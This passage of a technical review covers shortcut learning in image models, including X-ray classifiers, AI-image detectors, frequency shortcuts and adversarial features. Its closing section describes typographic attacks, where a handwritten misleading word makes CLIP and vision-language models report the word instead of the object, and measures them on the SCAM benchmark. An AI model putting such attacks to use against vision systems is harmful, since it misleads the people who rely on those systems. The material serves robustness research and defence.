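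All four existing models that Cooke and colleagues tested changed their predictions for diseases the researchers had not tried to add to the scans. ElixrB, a large pretrained model, ranked scans 58 to 75 percentile points higher for pneumonia or oedema (fluid in the lungs). Ark+, another large model, was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. The researchers suggest that the models have learned that sicker patients tend to have several findings at once.

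The edits sometimes appeared to add more than the requested disease. When the researchers asked for oedema, the radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the scans, and for most other diseases they saw one in 35% to 50%. A model that reports an enlarged heart in these scans may therefore be right. RoentMod is also built on RoentGen, whose images Zhang and colleagues' contrast detective distinguished from real scans almost perfectly. RoentGen made those images from scratch, while RoentMod alters real scans, and Cooke and colleagues found that pixel brightness changed only in the expected region. Even so, the models may sometimes be reacting to traces of the generator.

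The researchers then trained a new network on NIH scans and edited copies of them. The table compares the AUC of this network and an existing public model trained on the same NIH collection without edited images.

| Finding | NIH, without edited scans | NIH, with edited scans | PadChest, without edited scans | PadChest, with edited scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
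| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains were large on the NIH's own scans but small on the Spanish ones, except for hernia. The two networks may also have been trained differently in other ways, so the edited images may not account for all of the gains. Ark+, which was trained on many more collections, reached 0.877 for pneumonia on PadChest, far above either network.

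Retraining removed most of the false reactions but introduced a new error. Because every edited scan had only one added finding, the network learned that diseases rarely occur together, and it now tends to underestimate the probability of a second disease when it detects one.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

Tools that distinguish photographs from AI-generated pictures have the same problem. Most of their training datasets store real photographs as JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space, and generated pictures as PNG files, which discard nothing. A network can then learn to detect JPEG compression instead of traces of the generator.

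In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested detectors of generated images on GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight image generators. Even light JPEG compression led detectors to label many of the generated pictures as real. Compression might have destroyed the generators' traces, so the researchers also compressed real photographs that had never been compressed before. One detector recognised 80.5% of them as real without compression, 94.8% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. These photographs contained no generator traces, so the compression itself made the detector more likely to label them as real.

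Image size also predicted the label. Each generator produces pictures of a fixed size, while photographs vary in size. A detector that resizes every input to 224 × 224 pixels shrinks large pictures more than small ones. Detectors trained on 128-pixel generated pictures did worst on real photographs of about that size.

The researchers then retrained the detectors on photographs and generated pictures with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer, even though the new training sets had less than a quarter as many images. Accuracy fell slightly on generators with the same picture size as the training generator, which suggests that size had inflated the earlier scores.

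Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, offer a measure that distinguishes a learned bias from ordinary fragility. A detector gives each image *x* a score *C*(*x*) from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). The score shift under an edit *T*, such as compression, is

Δ(*x*) = *C*(*T*(*x*)) − *C*(*x*)

They average the shift over real images and over generated ones, then add the two averages. If compression only hides the evidence, the detector's output should rise towards 0.5 for real images and fall by a similar amount for generated ones, so the sum should be close to zero. If the detector treats compression as a sign of one class, both averages move in the same direction. The overall score is the absolute value of this sum, averaged over several strengths of the edit, and ranges from 0 to 2.

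They trained three small detectors to check the measure:

| Training images | Average shift, real | Average shift, generated | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only generated images compressed | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

A standard robustness test applies the same compression to both classes and records the loss of accuracy. The two biased detectors gave very similar results on such a test, although they err in opposite directions. The sign of the shift distinguishes them. Common processing steps strongly affected several of six recently published detectors.

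The measure is also flawed, because it can show a bias even when the training data are balanced. If a detector looked only for generator traces and labelled everything else real, compression that erased the traces would move generated pictures towards "real" and leave photographs where they were.

File formats still distort results. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which the JPEG settings in the file header alone separate real faces from generated ones. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy compression appeared to improve one detector on GenImage, but the apparent gain halved when every image was first saved in the same format. Saving real and generated images the same way is now a common precaution, and *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) uses it to rule out file format as an explanation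 for its results.

This precaution equalises only the differences that researchers know about. Grommelt and colleagues note that some generators, such as Stable Diffusion, add a hidden fingerprint to their pictures. A detector could learn the fingerprint from an otherwise matched dataset and then miss pictures from any generator that does not add one.

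## High-frequency patterns and other features people cannot see

JPEG compression traces that few people notice misled the detectors in the previous section. Ordinary photographs also contain patterns too fine or too faint for people to see, and some of them help predict what a photograph shows. Researchers have studied these patterns by separating coarse detail from fine detail and by searching for ones that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse.

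### Splitting an image by frequency

The spatial frequency of a striped pattern is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Wide stripes have a low frequency and narrow stripes a high one. Any digital image is a sum of such patterns with different frequencies, directions and strengths. A clear sky consists mostly of low-frequency patterns, while fur, gravel and sharp edges also contain high-frequency ones.

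The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains. For a greyscale image *X* that is *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, it is:

*F*(*X*)[*k*, *l*] = (1 ÷ √(*HW*)) × Σ *X*[*w*, *h*] e^(−2πi(*wk*/*W* + *hl*/*H*))

The sum runs over all pixels. *X*[*w*, *h*] is the brightness of the pixel in column *w* and row *h*, and *k* and *l* set the number of cycles across and down the picture. Each result is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives the position of the stripes. The inverse transform, *F*⁻¹, adds the waves together to recover the original picture.

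A row of four pixels with brightness 5, 3, 5, 3 is the sum of a constant 4, which has frequency zero, and the alternating pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, which has the highest frequency that four pixels can represent. Removing the high frequency leaves four pixels of brightness 4.

To split a whole picture, researchers arrange the transformed values *z* so that frequency zero is at the centre and frequency rises with distance *d* from it. They then choose a radius *r*:

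low part: *z*ₗ(*i*, *j*) = *z*(*i*, *j*) if *d* ≤ *r*, otherwise 0

high part: *z*ₕ(*i*, *j*) = *z*(*i*, *j*) if *d* > *r*, otherwise 0

Applying the inverse transform to each part gives two pictures that add up to the original. With a fairly large radius, the low part looks like a slightly blurred original, and the high part looks almost blank, with faint outlines and speckle. The high part is faint because the waves in natural photographs get much weaker as frequency rises. In a 32 × 32 pixel picture, a radius of 12 puts about 43% of the frequencies in the low part, and a radius of 4 puts only about 5% there.

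High-frequency patterns are not always invisible. A sharp, high-contrast outline contains strong high-frequency components that people see easily, while a very faint tint across the whole picture has a low frequency and may go unnoticed.

### Removing frequencies from the test images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used filters of this kind to test whether CNNs depend on detail that people do not need. They made two altered copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. One copy kept only the frequencies within a radius of 11. For the other, they deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%, removing the same ones from every picture. They judged from examples that the objects stayed easy to recognise, but did not test this on a group of people.

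They trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested it on all of them. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Low frequencies only | Random frequencies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random frequencies deleted | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

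A network trained without high frequencies made only about one percentage point more errors on ordinary photographs than a network trained with them, so the task hardly requires high frequencies. But the network trained on ordinary photographs had come to depend on them, and it made more than four times as many errors when they were removed from the images.

Filtering also adds ripples around sharp edges, so some of the extra errors may come from these unfamiliar marks rather than from missing detail. Adding layers helped little. A 92-layer network had an error rate of 25.75% on the low-frequency pictures. On photographs of house numbers, the filter raised the 200-layer network's error rate from 1.88% to 8.31%.

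Jo and Bengio's experiment supports the claim that CNNs depend on the mix of frequencies in their training pictures. This is narrower than their conclusion that CNNs tend to learn surface regularities and not abstract concepts. A network that still classifies 77% of the low-frequency pictures correctly must also have learned patterns that the filter doesn't remove.

### What networks learn from each part

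A network can sometimes classify an image correctly from the part that people can barely see. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and split test images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12. They show eight images for which the network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. They selected these eight to illustrate the effect, so they do not show how common it is. They found far fewer such cases with a different method, which separates the dominant patterns in an image from the weaker ones.

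They also tracked when a network learns each part by testing it during training on low-frequency copies of the training pictures. After one pass through the training set, it classified about 40% of the copies with a radius of 4 correctly. It learned to use finer detail later. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels barely learned to classify the radius-4 copies, and it needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. Many pictures in a class share coarse patterns, so learning those patterns first lowers the loss fastest when the labels are real. Shuffling the labels removes this advantage because the network can then only memorise individual pictures.

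To check this explanation, the researchers trained networks on only one part of each picture and tested them on ordinary photographs, where random guessing is right 10% of the time.

| Radius | Accuracy after training on the low part | Accuracy after training on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Wang, Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that low-frequency patterns carry over to new pictures much better. The right-hand column is weak evidence about high-frequency patterns, though, because those networks were trained without coarse structure, and ordinary test pictures are full of it. Testing them on the high-frequency part of new pictures would have shown more directly what they had learned.

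### Training pictures whose labels look wrong

Adversarial examples, the images with tiny changes used in adversarial training, provide better evidence that invisible patterns predict labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes cause errors by altering patterns that really do predict labels, and that networks learn these patterns because they also work on new photographs. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flaws of the networks.

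Their definitions use a task with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. With E for the average over images and labels, the definitions are:

useful: E[*y* × *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

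δ is any change to the image within an agreed limit, and the second condition uses the worst such change for each image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even when γ is 0.

Suppose an outline feature averages +0.9 for one class and −0.9 for the other, while a faint pattern averages +0.3 and −0.3. If an allowed change can shift either value by 0.5, then in the worst case the first class's average falls to 0.4 for the outline and −0.2 for the faint pattern. The faint pattern helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. The definitions do not depend on frequency, so a non-robust feature can be coarse or fine.

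Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and picked a new class *t*, say "cat". They calculated the small change that made a normally trained network most confident in the new class:

*x*(altered) = the *x*′ within distance ε of *x* that has the lowest loss *L*(*x*′, *t*)

Researchers labelled an altered picture of a dog "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on pictures altered and mislabelled in this way, then tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

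In one version of the training set, each new class was random, so the visible object was unrelated to the label. In another, every class had a fixed replacement, so all dogs were labeled "cat". A network trained on this second version that learned only from visible features would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
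|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the pictures with fixed new classes, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures with the highest test accuracy were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50, as one would expect if the networks learn the same faint patterns.

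### Objections to the feature account

The altered pictures may contain weak traces of visible features as well as invisible ones. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that robust features explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy when the new classes are random. This objection is weaker for the version with fixed new classes, because any such trace would have to outweigh a clearly visible object that indicates the wrong class.

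Some adversarial examples do not depend on predictive patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) exploited quirks of a single classifier to construct pictures that it misclassifies but that other networks, trained in the same way, still classify correctly. When Crawford and colleagues trained on such pictures, test accuracy was no better than guessing, at 11.3% with random new classes and 7.8% with fixed ones. After small rotations, crops and colour changes, the attacked network returned to the correct label for 86% of these pictures, whereas it kept the wrong label for 95% of ordinary adversarial examples.

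Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each type is by checking whether an attack on one network also changes the average output of four others trained from different random starts. They counted a change as small if it was less than a tenth of the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. Among successful attacks on a standard ResNet-50 that changed pixels by at most 3/255 of the brightness range, 39.6% had a small effect on the other networks. When the limit was 8/255, the share was 0.2%, so larger attacks mostly alter patterns that several networks use. The method could overestimate how common single-network quirks are, because it may also count predictive patterns that only the attacked network had learned.

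In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a classifier trained with labels but dispute that they are useful more generally. They made one set of pictures that kept mainly the robust features of a supervised classifier and another that kept mainly its non-robust features. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of a picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing added noise. For the last three, they trained a simple classifier on the network's output to measure what it had learned. They divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

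On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features from the networks trained without labels also transferred poorly. Adversarial examples fooled different architectures trained with labels but rarely networks trained by another method. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to a training method.

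Networks trained on wrong-looking labels can still classify real photographs, but this result limits what that finding means. Like the watermark on cartons, the patterns they learn can predict a label but be of little use for anything else. The training methods may also cause some of the poor transfer. For example, one method trains networks to match heavily altered copies of a picture, and the alterations could erase faint patterns before the network learns them.

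### Frequency shortcuts for single classes

A network may also use particular frequencies for one class only. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for such frequency shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from its pictures and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most, then reduced the test pictures from all classes to those frequencies.

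They counted a shortcut when the network still recognised many of the filtered pictures of a class and also gave that class's label to many filtered pictures of other objects. The first number in each table cell is the share of the class's filtered pictures that the network recognised, and the second is the share of other classes' filtered pictures that it wrongly gave that label.

| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat | Airliner |
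|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% | 8% / 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% | 54% / 22% |
| VGG-16 | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% | 66% / 4% | 18% / 1% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| ResNet-18 with stylised pictures | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% | 46% / 13% |

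The ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras from 5% of the frequencies. It also labelled 12% of the other filtered pictures as zebras, an error it almost never made on unfiltered ones. In the last row, the network recognised 98% of the Siamese cats, but this is less impressive because it also gave that label to 55% of the other filtered pictures. Filtered pictures look nothing like the training pictures, and a network may assign most of them to some default class.

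#### Low or high, texture or shape

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that networks learn low frequencies first, but the order depends on the data. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues made four artificial datasets of four classes each. In each dataset, one class had frequencies from only a single band, which ranged from the lowest to the highest across the datasets. A ResNet-18 learned that class first every time, even when its frequencies all came from the highest band. The order depended on how easily the frequencies distinguished the class from the others.

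The same happened with photographs. For each class, the researchers counted how many of the other nine had weaker waves on average at each frequency and how many had stronger ones. Zebra pictures stood out for strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures for weak waves at almost every frequency. The ResNet-18 learned to distinguish both classes early in training.

A set of frequencies can carry texture, shape or colour. The zebra shortcut seems to consist mainly of stripes, since the network confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes a zebra but labelled a horse an ox. The Siamese cat shortcut in the last row of the table, which appeared after training on stylised pictures, consists mainly of shape.

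#### Larger networks and altered training pictures

The shortcuts varied with the network and the training pictures. The ResNet-50 relied less than the ResNet-18 on a few frequencies to recognize zebras, but it had a shortcut for airliners that the ResNet-18 lacked. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each picture, weakened the zebra shortcut and strengthened the one for container ships. AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of alterations, weakened both, but average accuracy on the unfiltered pictures fell from 92.0% to 86.2%.

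A ViT also recognised 82% of Siamese cats and 92% of container ships from the frequencies chosen for the ResNet-18 trained with stylised pictures. It wrongly labelled 22% of the other pictures as Siamese cats and 25% as container ships. The researchers conclude that the shortcuts come from the data. As long as a few frequencies separate a class from the rest, a larger network can still learn to use them.

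Such a shortcut can also survive a test on new pictures. The researchers collected drawings, paintings, toys and other depictions of related objects, and counted an answer as correct if the network gave the matching original class. The ResNet-18 was right 43% of the time for fishing vessels, which resemble container ships in texture, compared with 37% on average. For horses, where the expected answer was "zebra", no network was right more than 6% of the time. The horse result is weak evidence of a flaw, because a horse's lack of stripes is a good reason not to label it a zebra.

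Testing frequencies one at a time can miss groups that matter only in combination. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) instead searches combinations in several stages. It samples random combinations of frequencies, favours those that give the network the lowest loss on a class, and takes the best combination from the last stage as the class's dominant frequencies. This search makes the method practical for networks trained on ImageNet, whose images have far more frequencies than CIFAR-10's.

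### What filtering, blurring and adversarial training cost

The easiest remedy is to add filtered copies of the images to the training set. In Jo and Bengio's experiment, this cut the gap between the network's best and worst results across versions of the test set from 18.15 to 1.88 points, and raised the error on ordinary photographs by only 0.15 points. However, the test used the same filters as the training, and Jo and Bengio doubt that the network learned more than to tolerate them.

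Blurring removes fine detail from every picture, and Jiang and colleagues used it to suppress texture. Wang, Wu and colleagues achieved a similar effect inside the network by smoothing the small filters in its first layer, without retraining. They added to each weight *w* a fraction ρ of its eight neighbours:

new *w*(*i*, *j*) = *w*(*i*, *j*) + ρ × Σ neighbouring weights

Setting ρ = 1 is roughly the same as blurring the picture before the network processes it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, including under an attack that alters the picture in repeated small steps, changing each pixel by at most the stated share of the brightness range in total.

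| Network | Unaltered pictures | Attack up to 0.03 | Attack up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard training, smoothed filters | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarial training, smoothed filters | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing the standard network's filters lowered its ordinary accuracy by 22.5 points and raised its accuracy under attack by about 8 points. Much of the drop probably comes from changing the filters without retraining, since Jo and Bengio's network lost only about one point when trained on low-frequency pictures from the start. The small gain under attack suggests that removing fine detail leaves most non-robust features in place.

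Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst allowed change to each picture:

E[max over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)]

If non-robust features predict the label, a network that stops using them should become less accurate on ordinary pictures. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. It raised accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but under attacks of up to 16/255 the adversarially trained network was only 14.2% accurate. An attacker had to change pixels by an average of 0.051 of the brightness range to alter the patterns this network used, compared with 0.013 for a standard network. Wang, Wu and colleagues used a different network and training recipe and measured a larger drop in ordinary accuracy, about 15 points. Their adversarially trained network had smoother first-layer filters and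 responded less to the finest detail.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its own weights, is a weaker alternative. Crawford and colleagues found that it removed many of the errors specific to one network. But the change needed to alter the patterns the network used stayed at 0.013, so the network still relied on equally fragile patterns.

Another approach is to remove the fragile patterns from the data. Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the original training picture. Standard training on these adjusted pictures gave a network some resistance to attack. In the replication, its accuracy was 42.2% under attacks of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original pictures. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared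 with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues measured only 3.5% under a stronger attack limited to 4/255. At 8/255, most successful attacks on such networks also changed the output of other networks trained on the same pictures, so the adjusted pictures must still have contained fragile patterns that predict the label.

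## Written words that change what an image-text model sees

A typographic attack places a misleading written word in a scene so that a model reports the word instead of the object. The word may be handwritten and readable by anyone, unlike the patterns that create adversarial examples, which people cannot see. The attack works through the word's meaning, so an attacker can choose the wrong answer by choosing what to write. A watermark, by contrast, becomes a cue because it happens to accompany one class. CLIP is especially prone to typographic attacks because of how it learns from captions.

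### How CLIP compares pictures with captions

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, of the same length (512 numbers in the smaller models). The similarity between an image vector *u* and a caption vector *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

During training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures with their captions and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. The loss for picture *i* is:

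loss(*i*) = −log( e^(*s*(*i*, *i*)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(*s*(*i*, *j*)/τ) )

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and τ is a small number that CLIP also learns. The loss falls as a picture becomes more similar to its own caption than to the others. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way.

A model can lower this loss by using any property of a picture that helps to identify its caption. If a batch contains photographs of several similar tins and one caption reads "a tin of peas", the word printed on the tin is the best evidence for the match. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that CLIP confuses words with objects because text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names. Kauffmann and colleagues gave a similar explanation for CLIP's response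 to logos.

To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with one caption per class and chooses the most similar one. The table shows an example for an apple, with invented similarities and τ = 0.01, about the value in OpenAI's released models.

| | Plain apple | Apple with a label reading "iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "a photo of an apple" | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Similarity to "a photo of an iPod" | 0.20 | 0.27 |
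| Probability of "apple" | 99.3% | 4.7% |

The labelled picture matches "apple" almost as well as before. The answer changes because the label raises the similarity to "iPod", and dividing by τ turns a lead of 0.03 into odds of e³, or about 20 to 1. The caption "an apple with a label reading iPod" would describe the picture better than either name, but a classifier limited to a list of class names can't choose it.

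### The first demonstrations

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined individual neurons in CLIP and found some that responded to the same concept in different forms. One responded both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". Writing a word in a picture can therefore activate some of the same neurons as showing the thing itself.

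The Decoder, a news site, described three of the resulting errors. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, a dog with the word "pizza" in the picture as a pizza, and a poodle covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank. The researchers used RN50x4, one of the smaller CNN versions of CLIP. They chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples do not show how often such errors occur.

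### Separating the word from the object

Materzyńska and colleagues tested how closely CLIP's image encoder links a written word to the thing it names. Using only the image encoder, they matched photographs with pictures of class names written on a white background. The encoder matched 10.6% of ImageNet photographs to the right name out of 1,000, and 15.6% of photographs of places to the right name out of 365. Both figures are far above chance but well below the 56.7% and 37.3% that CLIP reached with ordinary captions.

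CLIP can also match strings of letters that have no meaning. Given a picture of a nonsense string such as "vfnpcd", it found the same string among 20,000 candidates 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. Reading letters therefore seems partly separate from recognising objects, and the researchers tried to isolate the reading ability.

Multiplying every CLIP vector by a matrix *W* reduced its 512 numbers to 256. Training on ImageNet photographs with printed words rewarded *W* for giving a photograph a similar vector with and without the word, and penalised it for matching the photograph to the word. A further penalty, ‖I − *WW*ᵀ‖, kept *W* close to a matrix that rotates the vectors and discards some directions without distorting the rest. Without this penalty, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 12.9%.

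With the penalty, accuracy on photographs with printed words rose from 33.0% to 40.6%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. The gain was much larger on 180 photographs of 20 real objects with misleading labels, from 49.4% to 77.2%. Although the researchers had trained the matrix only on digitally printed words, its effect carried over to real labels. When they instead trained a matrix to keep the written word and discard the rest, it worked best with only 64 numbers.

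### SCAM: handwritten labels in real scenes

A set of 180 photographs with eight misleading words is too small to compare many models. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object with 206 different words. Nine people used different phones to photograph objects at home, in shops and on streets, each object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word. The researchers then made two copies of every photograph, one with the writing painted over in the colour of the note and one with the same word added again in a standard computer font.

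The copies are counterfactual edits in which only the word differs. For 99 CLIP-type models, the researchers compared each photograph with two labels, the object and the written word. They averaged each label's vector over 32 phrasings, such as "a blurry photo of the clock". They asked models that answer in words to choose between the same two options. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score well below that means the written word usually decides the answer.

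The test measures cue preference. It always includes the written word among the possible answers, so its error rates would not apply to a classifier that doesn't have that word as a class.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Computer-printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger input, OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
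| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
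| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The models in the first six rows match images with text, and the others answer in words. "B" after a number means billions of parameters. Across all 99 matching models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with the handwritten word and 36 points with the printed one, although the two versions had the same outcome for about 85% of the photographs. Larger notes also lowered accuracy more.

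#### What makes a CLIP model vulnerable

The number of parameters made no clear difference among the matching models, but the training data did. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained on different selections from the same pool of web pictures. The model trained on pictures whose captions overlapped with ImageNet's class names scored 91.8% with the handwritten words. The model trained on pictures that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had rated as good matches for their captions scored 71.2%. OpenAI's model is easily misled by writing, so it may give higher ratings to pictures that contain the words of their captions and pass this weakness on to models trained on them.

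A small drop in accuracy may also mean that a model reads poorly. The ViT-B/32 models with the smallest training sets scored between 73% and 77% whether or not the word was visible, so their recognition was weak, but they showed no sign of being misled by the word.

Models with smaller patches were generally less accurate. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the one with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7%, and three of the four with 14-pixel patches scored 62% to 63%. The fourth, the very large ViT-bigG/14, scored 70.9%. Smaller patches may preserve the strokes of small letters better, though these models also differ in size.

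#### What changes when the model answers in words

Every LLaVA model in the study uses the same image encoder, the larger-input version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which scored only 33.9% by itself. LLaVA scored 58.4% with a 7B language model and 84.9% with a 34B one, so the language model can compensate for much of the encoder's weakness. Larger models did not always score higher, though. Gemma 3 did worse at 12B than at 4B, and Llama 3.2 Vision at 90B did worse than LLaVA at 34B. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

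To test the encoder's role directly, the researchers retrained a 7B LLaVA with a more robust encoder, which scored 74.8% by itself. The new LLaVA scored 45.5% with the handwritten words, compared with 54.7% for the original. It also scored lower without them (89.7% against 97.2%), so the new combination may have needed more tuning. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question did not help either.

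### The attention heads that carry the word

Each layer of a ViT has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much the summary token takes from each patch. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Dyslexify* that a small number of heads pass most of the information about a written word to the summary token.

Researchers printed the name of a wrong class on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. At each layer of several CLIP models, they then trained one simple classifier to name the object from the summary token and another to name the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the end.

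To find the heads responsible, they printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where the summary token's attention went. The score for a head is:

*T* = Σ over pictures of (attention to patches with text ÷ attention to all patches)

In a ViT-B/16, the text covered two of the 14 rows of patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would place about 14% of it on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, placed much more there. The word classifier's accuracy began to rise steeply only after those heads.

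One head in the ViT-B also attended more strongly to the patches of some ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which the researchers found incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags.

#### Switching the heads off

Dyslexify ranks the heads by *T* and tries switching them off in that order. A switched-off head contributes nothing to the summary token, but the patches still exchange information as before. If switching off a head makes the model more accurate on photographs with printed words, the head stays off; otherwise the method skips it. The search stops when accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall by a full percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row. The method needs no retraining and switched off at most 10.1% of the heads in any model.

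Removing the selected attention heads raised accuracy on photographs with printed words by 17 to 22 points across five sizes of CLIP. On ordinary photographs from the same 100 classes, accuracy changed by less than one point. The largest loss on any ordinary set was 1.7 points, on aircraft types. The researchers also varied the heads' attention without removing them. The less the summary token attended to the image patches through these heads, the less often the printed word determined the answer, which is direct evidence that the heads cause the error.

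In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and Dyslexify restored up to 19.3 points. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, learns an extra token to place before the class names. It did better than Dyslexify on the 180 photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues (82.8% against 60.6% with a ViT-L) but worse on two other sets of real labels.

#### Finding the heads with random directions

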